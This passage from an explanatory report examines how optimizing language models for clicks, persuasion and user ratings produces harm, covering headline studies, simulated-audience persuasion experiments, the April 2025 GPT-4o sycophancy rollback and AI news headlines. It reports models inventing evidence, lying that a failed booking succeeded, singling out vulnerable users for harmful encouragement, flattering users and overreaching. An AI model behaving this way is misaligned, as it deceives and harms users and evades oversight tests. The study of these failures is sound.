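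Wang and colleagues' remedy is to give the model tested explanations of why headlines work. The process has several steps:

1. A second language model reads small batches of winning and losing headlines and proposes reasons for the wins, such as a curiosity gap, a clear protagonist or a detail that matters to the audience.
2. The researchers check whether adding each reason to the model's instructions improves the headlines it writes across the whole training set.
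3. A search finds the combination of reasons that works best together.
4. They fine-tune the model on the headline pairs with these reasons, which they call the knowledge block, included in its instructions.

In their description, β limits how far the model can move from its starting point, and the knowledge block influences the direction. This helps, plausibly because a model told to focus on the protagonist can make winning headlines more likely by writing about people, without relying as much on one lucky word.

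Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines 38% of the time, against 31.5% for those from standard fine-tuning. If both shares come from the same comparison, evaluators had no preference in about 30% of judgments and preferred the new method in roughly 55% of the rest. The method also reduced clickbait, hyperbole and vocabulary loss, although it was not designed specifically to reduce any of them. The gains were largest when training data was scarce. The preference figures differ between versions of the paper, which circulated in January 2026 as *Why it Works*, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

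Wang and colleagues also tried penalising clickbait directly, using reasons from human experts, asking a language model for reasons without showing it any tests, and using four other programs that generate hypotheses. Each fell short on at least one measure. However, the evaluators stated which headlines they preferred, which can differ from what people click. These preferences also can't show whether readers would keep returning to a site that used the method.

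The second step matters because a reason can itself encourage clickbait. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a system that generates hypotheses about which headlines win, including one that words like "secret", "never told" and "shocking" help. If the researchers had judged the generated headlines only on expected clicks, this reason could have passed the check and ended up in the instructions.

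### Penalising clickbait word by word

Developers can also leave the model as it is and restrict it while it writes. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, argue that clickbait takes ordinary techniques too far. Holding back one detail invites interest, for example, whereas holding back the main fact is clickbait. Their system rewrites a neutral headline one word at a time and adjusts the score of each possible next word:

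score = ln p + a × E − b × C.

Here p is the model's own probability for the word. E is the strength of the techniques the editor wants, and C is the probability that the headline so far is clickbait. The weights a and b determine how much each counts. Two small classifiers supply E and C. Their training data included unfinished headlines as well as complete ones so that they could judge a headline partway through.

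C can't exceed 1, so with b at 1, the value the researchers used, the penalty cuts the odds of the most clickbaity word relative to a harmless one by a factor of about 2.7 at most. That would make little difference to a model whose training had raised the odds of "shocking" 110-fold. Cancelling that increase would take a b of about 4.7, which could also suppress much legitimate wording.

The classifier for C separated clickbait from neutral headlines almost perfectly, but the test was easy. The neutral headlines came from Reuters, and GPT-4o-mini produced the clickbait by rewriting Reuters headlines according to a list of clickbait techniques. The classifier may have learned to recognise GPT-4o-mini's version of clickbait rather than headlines that mislead readers.

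The paper's evidence for the whole system is five rewritten headlines with no reader ratings, and they are not very convincing. For a report that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million Pentagon contract, the system wrote "What is Behind the Pentagon's $450 Million Investment in Lockheed Martin?" without the penalty and "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" with it. The second headline omits the amount and hints at a scandal that the original didn't mention. An editor who checked it against the story would probably reject it.

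### Competing for a simulated audience

Upworthy's archive records clicks but not whether the headlines were accurate, so studying a model's tendency to invent facts requires a different experiment. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience and then checked the results for five kinds of harm. Both models are small by current standards, with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

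The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of US congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

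El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the version that most characters chose. In text feedback, it also learns to predict the characters' comments on both versions. Each method used 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing. After training, the models beat their untrained versions in 50.1% to 57.5% of contests.

GPT-4o then checked the test messages for harm. The table gives the share of messages it flagged, with the relative change in brackets.

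| Harm and task | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populist language, elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation, elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
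| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Unsafe encouragement, social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| Disinformation, social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, despite the instructions to be truthful. But many of the large percentages describe small numbers of messages. For example, the 57.1% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation was from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to 15. Qwen's social media disinformation rose more, from about 17 posts to 49. If each comparison is treated as two separate samples of 1,024 messages, Qwen's two increases in social media disinformation are the only ones of the 18 that are statistically significant at the usual threshold. Llama's social media disinformation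 fell, but after text feedback it was still higher than Qwen's.

El and Zou's abstract, which they kept when the ICML machine-learning conference accepted the paper in 2026, makes the trade-off look neater than it was because it combines results from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained 6.3 points over an even split while its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from a run that used text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain of 4.9 points with the increases in disinformation and populism from Qwen, which gained 2.4 points. Only the social media figures all come from the same run.

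El and Zou also repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Harm rose in 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populist language increased in every comparison with both audiences, but with the second audience election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The kinds of harm that appeared therefore depended partly on how the researchers described the audience.

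### What the harm checks counted

The disinformation check flagged any message containing a number that was not in the source. It caught a post that gave the death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, as 80 when the article said at least 78. It would miss a false statement without numbers, and it would flag a harmless remark such as "one of two great reasons to buy". The misrepresentation check flagged text that recommended or justified deceptive business practices, so it did not directly test whether a sales pitch was itself deceptive.

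Populist language is also a debatable measure of harm. The check looked for phrases like "take back" and "the system is broken", which many kinds of politicians use sincerely. El and Zou count such language as harmful because it can spread distrust and division, but a candidate's supporters might think the speech was good.

To test the checks, people labelled 20 messages for each kind of harm. GPT-4o's labels matched theirs on 18 of the 20 for four of the five kinds. For unsafe encouragement, it missed four of the ten messages that people considered harmful.

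El and Zou tested only the sales task on real people. Thirty-eight participants compared product descriptions that Llama had written before and after training, and chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 judgments, or 56.2%. The simulated characters had chosen it 55.9% of the time. The match is encouraging, but the judgments covered only 49 pairs of descriptions, and El and Zou treated all 925 as independent. If people largely agreed about each pair, the evidence would be closer to 49 observations than 925, and a 56% preference among 49 could easily be due to chance.

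The participants judged which description made them more likely to buy, and nobody asked them whether it was accurate. Llama's sales pitches also had one of the smaller increases in harm, from about 23 flagged messages to 27. So the human test supports the claim that training on simulated customers makes pitches more persuasive, but it provides little evidence about whether people reward false ones.

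When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks. A ban on election tasks would not have prevented the largest increase they found, in social media posts about the news.

### A prosecutor and a simulated juror

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an independent replication, though it uses a different task. Models played prosecutors in 1,221 historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. They had three rounds to persuade a simulated juror to convict and were allowed to use only evidence from a fixed list. Because the list was complete, the researchers could identify invented evidence more reliably than in an open-ended sales pitch.

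In one experiment, researchers rewarded language models for raising a juror's estimated probability of conviction. With a juror who began at 10%, the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, raised the estimate by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. The number of claims it invented rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims in two tasks they had never practised, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

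This increase was much larger than any in El and Zou's study, probably because the training was more intensive. El and Zou's models learned once from the better of two messages, whereas Wei and colleagues updated theirs repeatedly on a precise score. That pattern fits Goodhart's law, since the early gains came with less invention than the later ones. Models also invented evidence less often when trained against a juror who started out neutral (73% of cases) than against a sceptical one (nearly all cases).

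The tactics most strongly associated with success included false claims and pressure on the juror, along with some legitimate tactics such as logical argument. The reward didn't distinguish between them, so training didn't favor the honest ones.

Some of the false claims may have been mistakes rather than lies. When the researchers showed the models their own false claims and asked whether the evidence supported them, models from later in training more often said yes. Training the models to spot fabrications raised their accuracy to nearly 100% but barely changed their use of improper tactics.

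Explaining which tactics were acceptable helped before training began, but the benefit faded as the models learned what won. Some wrote out the forbidden tactics in their reasoning and then used them anyway. Wei and colleagues had more success when they changed the reward:

reward = final belief − initial belief − 0.3 × number of kinds of improper tactic.

Correct formatting also earned a small bonus. Against the sceptical juror, belief could rise by at most 0.9, so using three kinds of improper tactic cancelled the largest possible gain. The table shows the result after 200 rounds.

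| Starting point | Model | Fall in improper tactics | Increase in persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Qwen3-4B | 56.7% | 27.3% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| Model that first imitated honest arguments by GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-4B | 72.1% | 31.0% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 60.5% | 48.5% |

The penalty reduced threats and other pressure more than falsehoods, but the models gained much less persuasive power than without it. One possible reason falsehoods fell less is that the penalty counted each kind of tactic once per case, so six invented facts drew the same penalty as one. Qwen3.5-35B both played the juror and checked for the tactics, so any falsehood it missed could persuade the juror and escape the penalty.

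### Learning which users to mislead

Headline tests use the combined response of thousands of people, whereas a chatbot can adapt to the person it is talking to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., November 2024) studied what a model might learn from individual thumbs-up ratings, five months before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B with a method that needs only a good or bad rating of each answer, not comparisons between pairs of answers.

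Another language model played the users. In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation such as drug use and rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the first setting reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from details about them and encouraged them, while giving the others sensible advice. The researchers had described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to pick out, but the same effect appeared when the descriptions omitted these traits. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed because the tests don't reproduce the situations in which the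 model misbehaves.

Two countermeasures had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety-training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even at 75% of the total, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about the reservation, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in that weather.

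An editor's veto has a similar weakness, because it removes only the headlines the editor recognises as misleading, and writers can still come up with subtler ones. However, a writer can understand why the editor rejected a headline, whereas the model in this experiment learned only from the conversations that remained.

### What simulated audiences can and cannot show

A simulated audience lets researchers do things that would be unethical or too expensive with real people, such as rewarding a chatbot for encouraging drug use. It also lets them compare countermeasures fairly. Wei and colleagues could train the same model on the same cases with and without a penalty, whereas Reach's managers had no second company where they could try different targets. Such experiments can show that a reward can produce a harm nobody intended.

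A language model is a much less reliable guide to what readers want before it is trained on audience data. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) tested models on 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines with a clear winner. When asked which headline a reader would click, Qwen3-8B picked the winner only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, while Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model, picked it 72.1% of the time. After training on earlier Upworthy click data, Qwen3-8B reached 86.5%, and even a model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2%.

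The untrained Qwen model tended to choose headlines with question marks, which real readers clicked less. If a publisher used it as a simulated audience, a headline-writing model trained on its choices would learn to ask more questions and lose clicks. Jung and An also cite evidence that giving a simulator a personality doesn't solve the problem. In one study, a panel of ten invented characters ranked Upworthy headlines less accurately than a single prompt about a generic reader. El and Zou's 20 characters may have had the same weakness, although their human test suggests that it mattered less for product descriptions.

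Training a simulator on real clicks helps, but it has limits. Jung and An's 86.5% applies to pairs in which one headline clearly won. When the trained model chose among all the headlines in a test, about four on average, it picked the best one 46% of the time. *LOLA*, an earlier study that used 17,681 of Upworthy's headline tests, found much the same for a similar model. The advantage over an untrained model also disappeared for news clicks when both models were given a reader's reading history. The text of a video hardly predicted how long people would watch it.

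Jung and An also cite a review of more than 100 simulation studies, which found that simulators often get the direction of an effect right but are less reliable about its size. This is a reason to trust the increase in misrepresentation that El and Zou found more than any particular percentage. Some of their other results changed direction when they changed the audience, so those deserve less confidence.

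Real people might punish false claims that a simulated audience lets through because, as El and Zou point out, people can use outside knowledge to catch them. Training on real feedback might therefore produce less disinformation. But readers can't catch claims they have no way of checking. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, the lie worked because users couldn't see that the booking had failed. Scepticism alone isn't a safeguard either, since the more sceptical juror in the Old Bailey experiment led to more invented evidence.

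None of these simulations includes an audience that can get bored. Upworthy's headlines drew fewer clicks as its style became familiar, but each of El and Zou's characters chose between two messages with no memory of earlier ones. Such a simulated reader would respond to the hundredth "shocking" headline just as it did to the first.

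## Engagement signals in deployed chatbots and news products

Unlike those simulated readers, real users can complain. Many did in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o after training it partly on user ratings. GPT-4o was then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. The company published two accounts of what went wrong, and reporters later interviewed many of its staff. Far less is known about the generative tools that publishers and Google now use on news.

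### Two accounts of the GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains each update on a mixture of reward signals. According to OpenAI, these signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. For the April update, engineers added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data.

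Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A model can become more sycophantic in this way without anyone deciding to reward flattery.

| All figures invented | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
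| Honest answer | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one when the thumbs signal counts for more than a third of the total. Below that, adding the signal looks harmless.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. If the problem was short-term feedback, a longer-term measure of satisfaction should help, and OpenAI promised to give such measures heavy weight. If the problem was a weakened main signal, a longer-term measure of what users like could also weaken that signal.

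The launch process had no test for sycophancy. The update did well on the standard test sets and in the A/B test, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

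### The version called HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published in November 2025, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes how engineers made many candidates for the April update and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, a version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

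Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and objected. A member said it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. The company released HH despite the objection.

The employees and the company disagree about how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a specific concern about sycophancy as well as a vague sense that something was wrong.

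The withdrawal also solved only part of the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Going back further would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. An editor who dislikes a winning headline can replace it and keep the story, but OpenAI could not remove GG's flattery and keep those gains without more training.

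### Training on millions of comparisons

OpenAI had used its users' preferences before the April thumbs signal. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) covers the "code red" that Altman declared in December 2025 over competition from Google. People who had worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that the company trained it heavily on users' choices between side-by-side responses, which ChatGPT asked for millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

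Early versions trained this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors pick the better of two models' answers. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. The company tracked these gains on internal dashboards and praised them in staff meetings. Engineers kept relying on user signals in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

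A rise in popularity without a rise in test scores doesn't prove that users were fooled. Someone who wants help with an email may reasonably prefer a clear, friendly answer, and a science test wouldn't measure that. But OpenAI had no launch test that could distinguish a friendlier answer from a more flattering one.

### Case reports and measurements of harm

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Schechner and colleagues reported that a support group had collected 250 cases, most involving ChatGPT. Such reports are strong evidence that a chatbot can reinforce delusions over long conversations, because the conversations show it happening. They can't show how common this is, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway. OpenAI and some outside experts consider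 the second question open.

The available measurements are poor evidence on both questions. After replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, or about 1.2 million. Because the count came after the replacement, it provides little evidence about GPT-4o.

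OpenAI had also worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may harm people, or unhappy people may use a chatbot more. Either way, the result is a problem for a company that treats frequent return as a sign of success, because some of its most frequent users are doing badly.

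### What OpenAI says it optimizes

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success and says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. But it also tracks how often people return, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. A company spokesperson called the aim "healthy engagement".

This resembles the position of a subscription newspaper and has the same merit. A person who gets bad advice may not come back, so return visits reflect some failures that a thumbs-up misses. But they don't fall when people enjoy being flattered, and HH did well on return visits.

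After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B test results were good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's judgment. Until then, it had used its measurements of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models before release, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even small updates.

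### Whether the changes lasted

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the decision hurt OpenAI, because the company was about to hold its developer conference and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

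A behavioural concern can therefore stop a launch at OpenAI, which is a change from spring 2025. But Jain could cite Astra's poor scores on alignment tests. The promise also covers the harder case of a popular model that a few testers dislike, and the Astra decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do then. Jackson objects that the company should not make such decisions alone, since its competitors have strong incentives to be less careful and no regulator could stop them.

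| Change announced in spring 2025 | Evidence since |
|---|---|
| Behaviour can block a launch | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over deception and overreach |
| Tests for sycophancy | OpenAI reports a large fall between GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
| Less reliance on short-term feedback | OpenAI says it changed its training; Altman later asked for "better use of user signals" |
| More control for users | Users can choose a style and adjust the chatbot's warmth |

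On tests designed to provoke sycophancy, flattering answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported in PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* (2026). In OpenAI's early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers. Some people were still complaining about flattery in September 2026, though a journalist who tried five ways of provoking it for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* came away with a better impression. Neither the complaints nor five informal tests can settle whether flattery is still a problem.

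An average can also hide the conversations where flattery does the most harm. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company reports finding it in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic's and OpenAI's percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the two companies.

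The commitment to rely less on user feedback is under the most strain. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for subscribers. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to goals that included raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. In his "code red" memo in December, Altman made "better use of user signals" a priority and gave topping the LM Arena ranking as an example of what this should achieve. He believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach. A spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, so that the chatbot can be warm without being overly agreeable.

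That balance is possible in principle, because a warm answer can still contradict the user. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI considered users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Executives also overruled staff who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it, but nothing in that account suggests that the staff had raised a behavioural concern.

### How a release decision can act like training

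If a developer stopped training on user ratings but still chose which version to release based on how many people came back, the model could drift towards whatever keeps people coming back.

1. Every update changes more behaviour than its makers intended, so the candidates differ in how much they flatter users, prolong conversations or admit ignorance.
2. The developer releases the candidate with the best return rate.
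3. Some of the behaviour that raises the return rate doesn't help users.
4. The next round of candidates starts from the winner, so its habits carry over.

This is selection, as in animal breeding, and it needs no training signal based on retention. Its strength depends on the number of candidates and on how closely the unwanted behaviour is tied to the return rate. If the candidates' flattery and return rates both follow a bell curve, choosing the best of n candidates raises flattery by an average of

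ρ × m × s.

Here ρ is the correlation between flattery and the return rate, s is the standard deviation of flattery among candidates, and m is the average of the highest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. The table uses a modest, invented correlation of 0.3 and the same s in every round.

| Candidates per release | Rise in flattery per release | Rise after five releases | Share of first-round candidates that the final model out-flatters |
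|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 s | 0.8 s | 80% |
| 5 | 0.35 s | 1.7 s | 96% |
| 10 | 0.46 s | 2.3 s | 99% |

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so five rounds is plausible. But s could be so small that nobody would notice even the change in the last row.

There is good evidence that developers choose releases partly by return rates. HH is one example. OpenAI also removed the automatic router that sent some free users' questions to slower reasoning models. A source told The Decoder that the router had reduced daily active users because these models can take minutes to answer. The router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. It was also expensive, and OpenAI pointed to user feedback, so the return rate may not have been decisive.

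An A/B test on a popular chatbot can also detect very small differences. If 40% of users come back each day and a million people try each version, a gap of about 0.14 percentage points would be statistically significant by the usual standard. Upworthy's tests were far too small to detect the effect of one extra negative word, but a chatbot company testing on millions of users could detect the gain from slightly more flattery without knowing that flattery had caused it.

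GG shows that habits carry over. OpenAI kept an update it knew was sycophantic because the update was also better at mathematics. But the habit wasn't permanent, since GPT-5 flattered users much less once OpenAI started measuring flattery.

The claim that unhelpful behaviour raises the return rate is the weakest step in the argument. After the April update, the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that people prefer flattery in side-by-side comparisons but find it annoying when it is constant, according to Fortune. Piper compared it to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that won taste tests and then met a public backlash. If that is right, flattery would lower a return rate measured over several weeks, and choosing releases by that rate would help guard against it.

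HH is evidence against this, since users in its A/B test had whole conversations with it and came back more often. But the test was small, and a version that wins for a few days can lose over a few months. The people who complained loudly in April may also differ from the typical user. The Information reports that ChatGPT's growth slowed after the colder GPT-5, and that OpenAI's leaders told investors it recovered after the warmer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. That supports a link between warmth and use, though users had also been disappointed by how little GPT-5's abilities had improved, and warmth isn't the same as flattery.

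HH isn't proof that selection matters either, because OpenAI had trained it on thumbs ratings as well as choosing it by return rate. Training was probably the larger influence. Picking one of five candidates conveys about 2.3 bits of information, while each side-by-side choice can convey up to one bit, and OpenAI was collecting millions of those a day through ChatGPT. Selection conveys too little information to teach a model detailed habits, but over successive releases it can still push a broad tendency like agreeableness in one direction.

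A developer could check whether A/B tests favor flattery by scoring every candidate for flattery before the test, then comparing the average scores of the winners and losers. It probably already has the records to do this. Like an editor's veto, a blocking test helps by removing bad candidates before the audience chooses, but it only catches faults that somebody has thought to test for.

### Rewriting stories for more traffic

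Publishers have used language models to produce more stories. At Reach, staff of the Mirror and the celebrity magazine OK! appear to have been trying Guten, the company's AI rewriting tool, by November 2023, and at least 20 titles were using it by late January 2024, according to the trade publication Press Gazette. Guten generates headlines, opening paragraphs and full articles from other Reach titles' stories, news agency copy and, in some cases, police press releases.

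Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* notes that rewriting lets Reach get more traffic from the same material. Reach told staff that its rewriting tool freed them from repetitive tasks and had "supported an increase in page views and article volume". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, whose service runs the underlying models, presents the tool as a way to free journalists for more valuable work.

Reach's claim doesn't measure how the tool affected the journalism. A site that publishes many more articles will usually get more pageviews, even if each new article has few readers. The company also gave no comparison with titles that didn't yet use Guten. The fall in original articles described earlier doesn't isolate the tool's effect either, because Reach was reorganising at the same time.

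Nothing in these accounts suggests that Guten learns from clicks, either. A later Press Gazette report quotes a description of the tool as "continuously learning", but that could refer to editors' corrections or better instructions. Unlike the headline models trained on Upworthy's tests, Guten may not favor sensational wording. Journalists and managers with pageview targets could still choose to rewrite the stories most likely to draw traffic.

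Other publishers use similar tools differently. Newsquest has 36 "AI-assisted" reporters, up from seven at the end of 2023, who turn press releases into stories and check the facts and quotations (Maher, *Newsquest now employing 36 'AI-assisted reporters'*). At the Plain Dealer in Cleveland, Ohio, an AI rewrite desk drafts stories from reporters' notes so that they can spend more time out reporting. In Columbia Journalism Review, an editor gives the example of a reporter who sat at families' kitchen tables to hear what their land meant to them. Most of these stories carry only the reporter's name, and the newspaper doesn't routinely tell readers about the software. These are staff members' descriptions, and a newsroom would need to count its reporters' original stories before and after to show that the time went into reporting.

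### Google's headlines in Discover

In late 2025, Google began testing AI-written headlines on publishers' articles in its Discover feed. Ars Technica had warned readers not to expect Valve's new Steam Machine to cost as little as a games console, but Engadget reports in *Google Discover is testing AI-generated headlines and they aren't good* that Discover's headline was "Steam Machine price revealed". Discover also used "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" to replace a headline about one AMD graphics card outselling a whole range of Nvidia cards at a German retailer. The Decoder points out that, in its own rules for Discover, Google tells publishers to avoid clickbait.

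Google at first called its AI headlines in Discover a small test to help people grasp articles more quickly, and for a while it seemed to be backing away from them. In January 2026 it confirmed that they were staying. The Verge's *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI* quotes the company's explanation that the feature "performs well for user satisfaction". That month, Discover put the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" on a PCMag article that reported the opposite.

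These are individual errors that journalists noticed, and nobody has published an error rate for a random sample of Discover's headlines. The errors also don't show that Google trained the system to win clicks. "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" is duller than the original, and all three mistakes could come from shortening a complicated story to a few words. Google's defence is more revealing, because it cites users' responses as the reason to keep the feature. Many people read a headline in a feed without opening the article, and someone who never reads PCMag's story has no reason to be dissatisfied with a false summary of it.

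Google has since described the headlines as titles for "trending topics", but they look like ordinary headlines and often link to a single story, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Android Authority warns that readers may therefore blame the publisher for a mistake. PCMag risks losing readers' trust over a headline its editors had no chance to reject, while Google benefits from satisfied users.
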